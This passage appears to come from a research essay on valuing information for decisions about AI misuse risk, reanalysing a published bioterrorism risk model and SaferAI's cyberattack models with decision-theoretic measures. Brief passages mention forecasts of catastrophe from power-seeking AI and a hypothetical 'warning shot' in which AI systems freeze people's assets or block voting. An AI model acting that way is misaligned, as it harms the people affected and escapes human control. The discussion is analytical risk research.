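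The survey of attempts does not meet these conditions. It has a continuous range of results, and Chade and Schlee point out that differentiability fails for normally distributed measurements when θ is the sample size. The survey's value still starts near zero, because the current estimate is well away from the threshold. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) explains why by distinguishing three situations, two of which apply here. A "confident" decision-maker has one best choice that no small change of belief would alter, and for measurements like the survey the marginal value of information starts at zero. An "undecided" decision-maker is exactly at a tie, so the slightest evidence settles the choice and the marginal value starts at infinity. The K = 100 column shows the undecided case, where a study that resolves 1% is worth $6 million.

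The third kind of decision-maker, the "flexible" one, can adjust an action by degrees, like a person choosing how much insurance to buy. For this decision-maker, small studies have a modest but positive marginal value. A developer that can cap risky requests at any level is closer to this case than one that must either release or restrict. Rare events are another exception, because seeing a single event can shift a belief a long way. If that shift would move a confident decision-maker past the threshold, even a short period of observation has value in proportion to its length.

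Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, objects that the theorem depends on how one measures information. If the decision-maker can pick the most useful study among all those that deliver a given amount of information, the marginal value is positive from the start and never rises. For example, instead of a survey that always resolves 1% of the log-variance, the developer might pay for an investigation with a 1% chance of revealing the exact number of attempts, say by gaining access to a criminal group's records, and a 99% chance of finding nothing. The investigation also resolves 1% on average, but it is worth 1% of $45.4 million, or about $450,000, which is more than 20 times as much as the survey. Few researchers can choose among all such studies, so the theorem is still a good warning about ordinary small samples.

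When several options are nearly tied, even a small study can be valuable. *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections* compares eight ways of treating elderly stroke patients. Perfect information would be worth €8,959 per patient, and the smallest study in the analysis, with a sample size of 16, would be worth €1,697. Returns diminish as the sample grows, probably because no option is clearly ahead.

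### Subtracting the cost

The expected net benefit of sampling (ENBS) is EVSI minus the cost of the study. In the simplest case, the cost is a fixed setup amount plus an amount for each participant. Suppose that an uplift trial costs $1 million to set up and $20,000 per participant, that the prior for uplift carries as much information as data from 50 participants, and that the result is available immediately and used for a year.

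| Participants | Share resolved | EVSI ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | ENBS ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33% | 5.8 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 50% | 9.4 | 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 100 | 67% | 12.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| 200 | 80% | 15.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 |
| 400 | 89% | 16.6 | 9.0 | 7.6 |
| 800 | 94% | 17.5 | 17.0 | 0.5 |

The best size is near 200 participants. Going from 200 to 800 adds $2.4 million of value but costs $12 million. Medical researchers usually choose a sample size differently, by aiming for a set chance of detecting an effect. Dymock, Marsh and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* that a trial that convention would dismiss as too small might still be worth its cost.

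Attempts behave differently because small studies of them are worth so little. If each percentage point of log-variance resolved costs the same, no study of any size is worth buying when that price is above about $670,000. Just below that price, the best purchase is a study that resolves about 18%. In *The Demand for Information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) found the same sudden drop in demand to zero as the price rises, in a general model with two possible states of the world.

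This jump can mislead a researcher who proceeds in small steps. At $300,000 per percentage point, the first point returns $19,000, so someone who checks after each step would stop. But 18 points would cost $5.4 million and return $12 million. Dymock and colleagues propose to calculate ENBS at every interim analysis of a trial and to stop when it is no longer positive. They note that the ENBS of the next batch alone is a lower bound on the value of continuing. When that ENBS is negative but perfect information would still repay its cost, they suggest looking two or three batches ahead.

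### Waiting for the result

A study cannot improve the decisions that people make while it is running. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* (2008) shows that earlier calculations in medicine excluded the patients inside a trial from those who would benefit, but not the patients treated elsewhere before the results came out. Correcting this error lowers the estimated value of every trial. It also favours smaller trials, because large ones take longer to recruit patients.

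Suppose the AI system will be in use for 18 months. If the 200-person trial reports after 6 months, its result is useful for the remaining 12, and the net benefit is $10.1 million as before. If it reports after 12 months, the net benefit is $2.5 million. If it takes more than about 14 months, the trial costs more than it returns.

The date of the result is often uncertain too. Hall, Edlin and colleagues (2012), in *Expected Net Present Value of Sample Information*, modelled a hypothetical 2,000-patient trial of a breast cancer drug that could report only after 388 patients had relapsed or died. The better the treatments worked, the longer this would take. They warn that such a trial might not report within the drug's useful lifetime, which would make its net value negative.

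In the example so far, the developer releases the system while the trial runs, but it could instead wait for the result. *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information* describes the same choice for regulators, who can approve a new drug while research continues or withhold it until the research ends. Holding the AI system back costs K − m, or $50 million a year in expected net benefit, so a six-month wait costs $25 million. With the $5 million for the trial, the total is $30 million, and the result would have to be in use for about two years to recover it.

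Releasing first is attractive only if the developer can later withdraw the system. If withdrawing it after a bad result cost an extra $40 million, the effective threshold for the remaining year would rise to $190 million and the trial's EVSI would fall from $15.1 million to $9.6 million. If the developer had published the model's weights, it could not withdraw them, and a trial completed after release would be worth nothing for that decision. The developer would then have to delay release to make use of a trial, and with these numbers the delay would be worthwhile only for a system that stays in use for at least two and a half years.

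The harm done by a delay also depends on whether the loss is permanent. Krebs, Bubela and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the substance in substantial evidence*, consider a new drug that is expected to cure 65% of patients, compared with 55% for the existing treatment. Two years of research would add 435.5 years of healthy life in total by improving later decisions. Krebs and colleagues estimate that waiting would lose 127.4 years, for a net gain of 308.1, so the regulator should ask for the research. But their estimate of the loss covers only the two years of waiting, as if all 900 patients who went without the drug could still be cured afterwards. If those patients missed their chance for good, they would lose about 0.88 healthy years each on average, or nearly 800 in total, and the regulator should approve the drug at once.

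### When the system changes first

Health analysts usually assume that a result stays useful for a long time. *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data* reports horizons of 5 to 15 years. Longer ones are easier to defend for rare diseases, where new treatments appear slowly. AI developers replace their systems much faster.

A result for an old system may still be informative about its successor. Suppose the successor has the same expected harm and the same prior log-sd for uplift, and the two systems' log uplifts have correlation ρ. A trial that resolves 80% of the log-variance for the old system then resolves ρ² × 80% for the new one. With ρ = 0.7, that is 39%, and the result is worth $7.1 million a year to the successor's developer, a little under half its original value. With ρ = 0.3, it is 7%, and the result is worth only $300,000. The value falls faster than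 the correlation because an old result is in effect a small study of the new system.

Researchers can partly protect their results from going out of date by studying things that last longer than a single system. How much an expert's help improves a novice's work, or which step of an attack most often stops beginners, probably changes more slowly than the uplift from a particular chatbot.

### How many decisions use the result

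All the figures so far are for one developer's decision about one system. The general rule for medicine, given by Meltzer and colleagues, is to multiply the value per patient by the number of patients in each future year, the share whose doctors will act on the result, and the share for whom it will still be valid, and to discount later years. Analysts often leave out these two shares, which makes research look more valuable than it is.

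Counting too few users understates a study's value. Meltzer and colleagues note that British analyses usually count only the UK population, less than 1% of the world's, although the findings are useful elsewhere. A developer that counts only its own decisions will likewise undervalue research that its competitors and regulators could use. This is an argument for paying for such research jointly or with public money.

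The number of decisions a study informs can also change which study is best. The uplift trial informs a decision about one AI system. The number of criminal groups does not depend on that system, so the survey might inform decisions by several developers over several years. The survey is worth $1.5 million per decision-year and the trial $15.1 million, so the survey becomes the better study once it informs a little over ten times as many decision-years as the trial. A survey that resolved only 1% of the log-variance would have to inform nearly 800 times as many.

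But those decisions may have different thresholds. The 1% survey is worth $6 million to a developer whose cost of restriction is $100 million, about 300 times what it is worth to one whose cost is $150 million. A small study that almost no one could justify alone may therefore be worth doing if enough decision-makers will see the result, because a few of them are likely to be nearly indifferent between their options.

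## Ranking the parameters of a published bioterrorism model

The examples so far used invented numbers. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives enough detail to repeat the calculation on a published model. Righetti estimates the yearly chance that a lone actor (one to five people not directed by a state or terrorist organisation) starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He then asks how much help from AI systems would raise that chance.

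The model multiplies six parameters, A × L × O × R × E × D, to get deaths per year. Righetti surveyed 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and rated the evidence for each parameter.

- A, the number of actors, counts people with the education and money to try. Righetti starts from US figures on degrees and wealth and scales them up to the world. He rates this evidence as high.
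- L, the laboratory success rate, is the share of these people who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered. The evidence is low. A panel of 12 experts put novices at 0–5% and highly skilled people at 55–75%, while the survey medians imply about 1% and 11%.
- O, the operational success rate, is the share of those who would also get past practical obstacles, including the police. The evidence is medium, and Righetti argues mostly from the record of other terrorist plots.
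- R, the radicalisation rate, is the share of people who would try in a given year. The evidence is low, though security agencies may hold private data.
- E is the chance that a release takes off and kills at least 10,000 people. The evidence is low. Righetti's estimate is 20%, with a 90% interval from 10% to 40%.
- D is the number of deaths if it does take off. The evidence is high because natural epidemics are a good guide.

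His main scenario assumes that AI systems have passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, AI access enables another 10% of STEM graduates (people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics) to complete a set laboratory task. In the second, a panel of judges rates attack plans made with AI help as satisfactory.

| | Wet-lab biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
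|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L, without → with AI | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| O | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R, per million people a year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Releases per 1,000 years (product) | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.3 → 10 |

Righetti's summary tables label O as the share who "would still be caught", but his totals follow only if the percentages are success rates. He leaves O unchanged in the AI scenario because the people AI newly enables would probably be less able than those who could have succeeded without it.

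With E at 20%, the releases in the last row give about 1.6 epidemics per 1,000 years without AI and 11 with it. Righetti's simulation gives a yearly probability of an epidemic of 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) without AI and 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) with it. PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI, while STEM graduates account for about 60% of the risk with AI.

Nearly half of the increase comes from an assumption that neither test would check. Righetti doubles R for everyone except the PhDs, reasoning that more people would try if they knew they were more likely to succeed. If R stayed the same, the yearly probability would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

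### Medians and expected losses

Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and he values the extra 12,000 at about $100 billion. But 2,000 and 14,000 are the medians of his simulated results, and the threshold calculation should use the mean. The mean must be higher than 14,000, because his simulation gives a 5% chance of at least 305,000 deaths a year, which alone adds more than 15,000 to the mean.

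If the results are roughly lognormal, the means are about 58,000 deaths with AI and 8,000 without. At Righetti's $8.75 million per life, the difference is worth about $440 billion a year, more than four times his figure. The calculations below use a rounded $500 billion as the expected harm, m. This estimate is much less certain than the median because it depends on the far tail of the distribution.

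The same choice between averages caused a dispute over forecasts of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI. A 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum split the catastrophe into six conditional steps and ran thousands of simulations, each multiplying one randomly drawn survey answer per step. It reported the geometric mean of the results, 1.6%. Rheingans-Yoo objected that a geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across different possible worlds into one subjective probability. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the chance of catastrophe is about 15%, but the geometric mean is 1.7%, and anyone who offered bets at those odds would expect to lose heavily.

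The essay also ranked the six steps by how sharply each one separated simulated worlds with a risk below 3% from worlds with a risk above 35%. It recommended research into whether people could contain an AI system that sought power. It did not compare the cost of any action with the harm the action would prevent, so it does not show how much that research would be worth to a particular decision-maker.

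### The ranking

Righetti does not calculate the value of information, so the ranking below is a new calculation from his 90% intervals. A 90% interval on a normal distribution spans 3.29 standard deviations, so a lognormal parameter's log-sd is ln(high/low)/3.29. Deaths per epidemic range from 0.1 million to 10 million, which gives a log-sd of ln(100)/3.29 = 1.40. The number of capable people with AI (A × L × O, summed over the three groups) ranges from 206,000 to 4.87 million, which gives 0.96. Take-off has a log-sd of 0.42.

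Righetti gives no interval for R across all groups, but R's log-sd can be calculated from the others. The yearly probability of an epidemic has a log-sd of 1.35, and subtracting the variance due to capable people and take-off leaves a log-sd of √(1.35² − 0.96² − 0.42²) = 0.85 for R.

Two of these figures need correcting. The interval for deaths mostly reflects how much epidemics vary in size, from an Ebola outbreak to slightly below COVID-19. A developer can't learn in advance how bad the next epidemic will be, but research could improve the estimate of the average. The sources Righetti compares put the average between 0.4 million and 4.5 million deaths, depending mainly on how they treat the very largest epidemics. If this range is treated as a 90% interval, its log-sd is 0.74.

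The figure for R is probably too small. R has a 100-fold interval in each group, which gives a log-sd of 1.40, more than the 1.35 for the whole yearly probability. The total can be less uncertain than R only if the simulation draws the three groups' rates mostly independently, so that a high rate in one offsets a low rate in another. But Righetti's reasons for doubting R apply to all three groups. For example, public records miss foiled plots, and terrorists' choice of weapons comes in waves. If he is wrong about one group, he is probably wrong about the others in the same direction. If the errors are fully shared, R has a log-sd of 1.40 for the three groups combined, and the interval for the yearly probability should be more than 300-fold instead of 85-fold.

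The same argument applies to capable people, whose log-sd could be as high as 1.33, the figure for STEM graduates alone. For STEM graduates, L has a log-sd of 1.12, O has 0.59 and A has 0.42, so L accounts for 70% of the log-variance.

Suppose a developer can remove all the added harm at a yearly cost of K. The table gives the value of learning each parameter exactly, in millions of dollars a year.

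| Parameter learned | Log-sd | K = $500 billion | K = $100 billion | K = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per epidemic, as published | 1.40 | 258,000 | 16,600 | 62 |
| Capable people, separate errors | 0.96 | 185,000 | 3,800 | 0.3 |
| Radicalisation rate, separate errors | 0.85 | 165,000 | 2,000 | 0.02 |
| Average deaths per epidemic | 0.74 | 144,000 | 800 | under 0.001 |
| Take-off | 0.42 | 83,000 | 1 | 0 |
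| Radicalisation rate, shared errors | 1.40 | 258,000 | 16,600 | 62 |
| Capable people, shared errors | 1.33 | 247,000 | 14,100 | 36 |

Deaths rank first before the correction, but below both capable people and the radicalisation rate after it. Capable people then rank first if the groups' errors are separate, and the radicalisation rate ranks first if the errors are shared. Take-off ranks last at every threshold, even though Righetti rates the evidence for it as low. His interval for it is only fourfold wide, and he discounts the survey on this question because the respondents split into two camps.

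At the two lower thresholds the developer restricts by default, so information has value only if it might show that the system is safe enough to release freely. When safeguards cost $10 billion a year, learning any one parameter is very unlikely to show this. With separate errors, learning only the number of capable people is worth $300,000, and learning any other single parameter is worth less. Learning all four parameters, but only the average for deaths, is worth about $150 million, because several moderately reassuring findings could together bring expected harm below the cost of the safeguards.

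Anyone who took Righetti's $100 billion as the expected harm would conclude that the decision is an exact tie at K = $100 billion, and that learning take-off exactly is worth $16.7 billion instead of about $1 million.

The value of a real study depends on how much log-variance it resolves. If a trial resolved 80% of the log-variance in the laboratory success rate, L, a study of the radicalisation rate, R, would have to resolve 72% of the log-variance in R to match it, or 51% with shared errors. Righetti expects R to be harder to estimate than the other parameters, except perhaps for governments with access to secret information. So on his estimates, L is probably the better target for most researchers, even if knowing R exactly would be worth more.

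### Calculating the values from simulation output

The lognormal formula is an approximation, because Righetti's model adds three groups together and uses beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1, for several of the percentages. An exact treatment needs simulation.

The most direct method is nested Monte Carlo. To value R, an analyst draws one value of R, draws many values of the other parameters while holding R fixed, and averages the payoff of each option. The analyst records the higher of the two averages, then repeats this for many values of R. The mean of the recorded payoffs is the first term of the EVPPI formula. With 1,000 values of R and 1,000 draws for each, the model runs a million times. *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) notes that both numbers need to be large, but that one set of draws of R is enough when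 a formula gives the average payoffs at each value of R.

The method is also biased. With few inner draws the averages are noisy, and the higher of two noisy averages tends to be too high, so a parameter that could never change the choice can seem to have some value. *Unbiased Monte Carlo estimation for the expected value of partial perfect information* (2016) shows how this slows the calculation. If the analyst uses as many inner draws as outer ones, the error shrinks with the fourth root of the computing effort, so halving the error takes 16 times as many runs, compared with four times as many in ordinary simulation. Other ways of dividing the runs between inner and outer draws shrink the error faster, but none as fast as ordinary simulation.

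In 2014, Strong, Oakley and Brennan replaced the inner loop with a regression. The analyst needs only the sample that the risk model has already produced, in which each draw has a value of R and a difference in payoff between releasing and restricting. Regressing the payoff difference on R estimates the average difference at each value of R, because the effects of the other parameters average out around the fitted curve. The analyst then picks the better option at each fitted value and averages the results.

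*Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (2013) uses an earlier version of the method, which assumes that the payoff difference is a linear function of the inputs. This assumption holds exactly for one factor in a product of independent factors, because average harm is proportional to that factor. Jackson and colleagues, whose HIV work uses the same approach, describe a more flexible regression based on Gaussian processes for groups of about five or more interacting parameters, but it becomes impractical when the sample is very large.

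Righetti has already done much of this work. For one chart, he sorted 100 million simulated results into bins by the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates and showed the median number of deaths in each bin. Taking the mean in each bin instead, subtracting the harm expected without AI and comparing the result with K would give a crude regression estimate of the value of learning that rate.

For a study of limited size, the nested method is slower still, because the analyst must also update the prior on each simulated dataset. Heath, Kunst and colleagues (2019), in *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information in Practice*, compared four faster methods:

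- The first regresses payoffs on a summary of each simulated dataset.
- The second reuses existing simulations and gives more weight to those that make a simulated dataset more likely.
- The third fits a simple model of the payoffs and rescales each term by the share of variance that the study would resolve.
- The fourth does the full updating for only 30 to 50 datasets instead of at least 1,000, and uses them to estimate how far a study would move the expected payoffs.

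They tested the methods on three published health models: a chemotherapy trial with several outcomes, a study of chronic pain with missing data, and an observational study. Each method took minutes or hours and gave similar answers to nested Monte Carlo, which took weeks. Speed matters less for a model like Righetti's, which only multiplies and adds. He ran a billion draws for a single chart. Speed would matter more for a risk model that simulated how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

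### A ranking that depends on the priors it questions

A sceptic may object that the ranking is circular, because it uses the experts' own estimates of their uncertainty to decide which of their judgements most needs checking. If Righetti's interval for take-off is too narrow, take-off will rank last and nobody will discover the mistake.

One response is to repeat the ranking with other people's estimates. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's draft and gave their own intervals. He advised them to spend about five hours on this. In the AI scenario, the median expert put the number of capable people between 50,000 and 850,000, the yearly probability between 0.08% and 4.3%, and yearly deaths between 500 and 550,000. Subtracting as before, and keeping Righetti's figure for take-off, gives log-sds of 1.75 for deaths, 0.86 for capable people and 0.74 for the radicalisation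 rate. At K = $100 billion, with expected harm held at $500 billion, these parameters are worth $30.1 billion, $2.1 billion and $0.8 billion respectively. They rank in the same order as in the uncorrected ranking.

That agreement is weak support because the reviewers had seen Righetti's estimates and reasoning before they gave their own, which he acknowledges may have anchored them. Taking the median of each end of the reviewers' intervals also hides disagreement. If one reviewer gives a range from 1 to 10 and another from 100 to 1,000, the medians are 50.5 and 505, a tenfold interval, although their ranges together span a factor of a thousand. Righetti reports several cases in which the reviewers' intervals do not overlap.

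Righetti's earlier survey had no such anchoring, and its results differ most from his own estimates on the radicalisation rate. For STEM graduates, the answers ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he relies more on comparisons with past events, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents. He may well be right, but if we treated the survey range as a 90% interval, the log-sd would be 2.8, twice the figure for shared errors, and the radicalisation rate would rank first by a wide margin.

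Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, responds more systematically by keeping every prior that the evidence allows instead of choosing one. This collection, called a credal set, can contain rival expert estimates, different assumptions about how parameters depend on each other, or different model structures. Iskandar distinguishes two quantities that an analyst can calculate from it.

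The first is the range of ordinary values of information across the set. The earlier system does either $10 million or $910 million of harm if released, and the developer can restrict it for $150 million. If the experts agree only that the probability of severe harm is between 5% and 30%, perfect information is worth $38 million at 5% and $98 million at 30%, but its value peaks at $118 million at about 15.6%, where the developer is indifferent between releasing and restricting. Iskandar proves that, for perfect information in general, testing the most extreme priors gives the exact lowest value, but the highest may come from a mixture of them.

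An analyst can compare this range with the cost of a study. Perfect information would be worth buying under every admissible prior if it cost $30 million, and under none if it cost $130 million. At $80 million the answer depends on the choice of prior, which the evidence cannot settle. Reporting a single value would hide that dependence.

The second quantity is the value of information to someone who follows a fixed rule for acting when the prior is uncertain. A cautious regulator might use Γ-maximin, which judges each option by its worst expected result across the set of priors. In the example, this regulator restricts because the expected harm from releasing could be $280 million. Perfect information is worth $98 million to them, which is inside the range.

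The value of information under Γ-maximin can also fall outside the range given by the individual priors. Suppose a developer can afford only one of two safeguards. One works only against novices, the other only against trained attackers, and the wrong choice costs $100 million. The probability that the attackers are novices is between 30% and 70%. Under any single prior in that range, perfect information is worth between $30 million and $50 million. Γ-maximin compares the safeguards by their worst expected loss, which is $70 million for both, so perfect information is worth $70 million. If the developer were willing to choose by tossing a coin, the expected loss would be $50 million under every prior, and the value of perfect information would fall to $50 million, back within the range. Because the choice of decision rule can matter this much, Iskandar recommends fixing it before seeing the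 results.

A small credal set for Righetti's model might contain his own priors with separate errors, the same priors with shared errors, and the median expert's priors. At K = $100 billion, learning the number of capable people is worth between $2.1 billion and $14.1 billion, and learning the radicalisation rate is worth between $0.8 billion and $16.6 billion. Learning the average number of deaths per epidemic is worth at most about $0.8 billion, and learning take-off about $1 million. The number of capable people is therefore worth more to learn than average deaths or take-off under all three priors, but whether it is worth more than the radicalisation rate depends on the prior. All of these figures hold expected harm at $500 billion, and a prior that changed expected harm would change the values much more than their order.

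The set also leaves out any link between parameters. Righetti suspects that people are more willing to try when they are more likely to succeed. In his simulations, raising the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their radicalisation rate to 1 per million leaves it below 33,000, but doing both takes it above 100,000. If the logarithms of the radicalisation rate and the number of capable people had a correlation of 0.5, learning the number of capable people would be worth about $16 billion at K = $100 billion, compared with $3.8 billion if they were independent.

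## Measures of changed belief that are used in place of decision value

Ranking the parameters of Righetti's model required knowing the cost of restricting the AI system, which Righetti does not give. Most work on AI risk leaves it out. Researchers instead rank parameters, or questions about the future, by how much each one would change an estimate of risk, and some call the result the value of information. The two main examples come from SaferAI, which builds risk models, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events.

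### Sharing out an increase in risk

SaferAI has produced the most detailed quantitative models of AI misuse so far. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from hobbyists sending phishing emails to state agencies stealing secrets. Each model multiplies the same four parameters as the invented ransomware scenario. The modellers estimate these parameters without AI and at two levels of AI capability, defined by the benchmark tasks a system can solve. The lower level matches the best systems of autumn 2025. AI at that level raises expected harm in seven of the nine models, and AI at the higher level raises it much further.

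Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players, to see which parameters account for the increase. The modeller switches the parameters one at a time from their values without AI to their values with it, and records how much the total changes at each switch. A parameter's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders of switching. Because the parameters multiply, Murray and colleagues use the logarithm of harm, which makes the order irrelevant. Each parameter's contribution is then the logarithm of the factor by which AI multiplies its mean.

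In the ransomware scenario at the start, AI multiplied the chance of getting into the network by 1.5, of installing malware by 1.6, and of disabling the backups by 1.25, and left the chance of locking the systems unchanged (a factor of 1). The logarithms of these factors are 0.405, 0.470, 0.223 and 0, so the four steps account for 37%, 43%, 20% and 0% of the increase.

Murray and colleagues find that no parameter drives the increase across all nine models. A parameter that matters most in one model can be insignificant in another, or can fall. The number of attempts per actor is never the largest contributor because, according to the estimators, more attempts attract more police attention and need infrastructure that attackers lack.

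These shares help a defender see where AI is changing attacks, but they are a poor guide to what to study because they use only the means. If the modellers knew every number in the ransomware scenario for certain, the shares would be the same, but no study would have any value. A parameter with a share of zero can also change which choice is best. Suppose the true chance of locking the systems is 35% instead of 50%, both with and without AI. The harm added by AI then falls from $40 million a year to $28 million, which is below the $30 million cost of restricting the system, so the developer should release it.

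Some of the shares are negative, possibly more because of how the estimates were made than because of AI. The estimators expected AI tools to give some attackers little help or to get in their way, such as a hacker group that steals credentials or a state spying operation. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the model without AI, which alone can lower a mean. With limits of 1 and 21 attempts and a most likely value of 5, the mean was 7. If an estimator raises the most likely value to 6 but gives limits of 3 and 10, the mean falls to 6.2. In the model, AI then reduces the number of attempts, although the estimator's best guess went up.

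### Sharing out the uncertainty

Murray and colleagues use a separate measure for uncertainty, Borgonovo's delta, which compares the distribution of total harm that the model gives now with the distribution that would remain if one parameter were fixed at a particular value. Delta is half the area between the two curves, averaged over all the values the parameter might take. It is 0 if knowing the parameter would leave the distribution unchanged, and it can't exceed 1.

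In the example with four lognormal parameters, delta is about 0.32 for attempts, 0.18 for harm per success, 0.14 for uplift and 0.10 for safeguard failure. Ranking the parameters by the value of knowing them exactly gives the same order. But delta does not depend on K, the cost of restricting the system. When K rises from $100 million to $1 billion, the delta for uplift stays at 0.14 while the value of knowing uplift exactly falls more than 200-fold. Delta includes changes anywhere in the distribution of harm, even those that no decision depends on.

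In the nine cyber models, fixing any one of the four parameters leaves much of the distribution unexplained, so Murray and colleagues conclude that all four contribute similarly to the uncertainty. This does not mean that researchers should study all four equally. In the lognormal example, no single parameter explains the total either, yet knowing one can be worth thousands of times as much as knowing another.

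The earlier methodology paper by Murray and colleagues defines value of information by the change in uncertainty about the risk. It suggests finding the parameters that most need work either by seeing which contributes most to the upper bound on risk or by looking for the most influential disagreement among experts. Murray and colleagues expect this to favour quantities, such as the number of actors, over probabilities, because a probability can't exceed 1 and a quantity has no such limit.

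That limit matters less when the probability is small. Righetti's radicalisation rate is a share of people, so it can't exceed 1, but its interval is still 100-fold in each group. A rule of studying quantities first would have given it lower priority.

### Whose uncertainty it is

Delta depends entirely on the ranges supplied. For one of the nine models, the model of ransomware attacks on small companies, Murray and colleagues asked human experts for estimates. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each gave about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds.

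The experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues suggest that experts may really be unsure how an AI system's ability to solve very hard benchmark tasks would affect crime. But they also note that the difference may arise because probabilities have an upper limit.

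They also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people perhaps should when they know that others disagree. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across the nine, with a mean of 0.38. One expert gave an estimate three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

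For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues took estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they prompted to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. One human specialist then reviewed all the results for implausible values. They could compare Claude's estimates with those of human experts only on the small-company ransomware model. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The gap grew when the parameters were multiplied together, so the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times Claude's.

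The five simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may be too similar. The human estimates became more heavy-tailed as AI capability increased, while the simulated estimates showed no clear pattern.

This weakens the finding that no parameter dominates the uncertainty. If the human experts' disagreement about quantities is typical, the simulated experts probably understate the uncertainty about the number of actors and the damage per attack, so delta is too low for those parameters. If a language model gives every parameter a similar range, the deltas will also be similar. Murray and colleagues call the language-model estimates experimental and advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They think the results are useful for setting priorities, but research priorities depend on the widths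 of the ranges, which are the least supported part of the estimates.

### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

The Forecasting Research Institute starts from a future event and asks what people would need to see to change their estimate of its probability. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. Each interview lasted about an hour and began with the person's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction (a fall in the population to below 5,000) by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by some earlier date and would raise the estimate a lot. A conditional tree is a diagram of such events with the probability of extinction at the end of each branch.

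A team of question writers turned the answers into 75 questions with detailed rules for what counts as a yes. For example, one expert imagined a "warning shot" in which AI systems shut many people out of some important part of life. The answer to the finished question is yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do one of five things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or preventing at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election.

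McCaslin and colleagues measure how informative a question is by how much its answer would improve a forecast. Let U be the extinction event and c a yes to the question. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. The expected gain in that score from learning the answer to the question is

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U|c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U|not c), P(U))

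where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no event it is

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

No question can add more to the score than learning U itself, which adds −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), where p = P(U). McCaslin and colleagues report each question's VOI as a percentage of this maximum. Without this scaling, people who think extinction very unlikely would give every question a tiny score, because they have little uncertainty to remove.

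Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, the chance of a yes at 10%, and the chance of extinction after a yes at 5%. For these to be consistent, the chance after a no must be (0.01 − 0.1 × 0.05)/0.9 = 0.56%. The two divergences are 0.0413 and 0.0012, so

VOI = 0.1 × 0.0413 + 0.9 × 0.0012 = 0.0052

The maximum is 0.0560, and the question's score is 9.3%. That is very good, given that the superforecasters' average for the best question in the study was 6.34%.

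Suppose the forecaster advises someone who will act only if the chance of extinction is above 10%. The answer will move the estimate to either 5% or 0.56%, and the person won't act in either case, so the question has no value to them.

The table compares it with a question about a rarer and more alarming event. That question has a 0.2% chance of a yes, which would raise the risk to 20%. To express values in money, the table replaces extinction with a disaster that would cost $1 billion and assumes that acting would prevent it completely. The threshold is then the cost of acting divided by $1 billion.

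| Question | Score (% of maximum) | Value, threshold 0.5% ($ million) | Threshold 1% | Threshold 3% | Threshold 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a yes, then 5% risk | 9.3 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.2% chance of a yes, then 20% risk | 1.5 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

The question with the higher score has more decision value at thresholds of 1% and 3%, but at 10% only the other question has any. At 0.5% neither has value, because the decision-maker would act whatever the answer.

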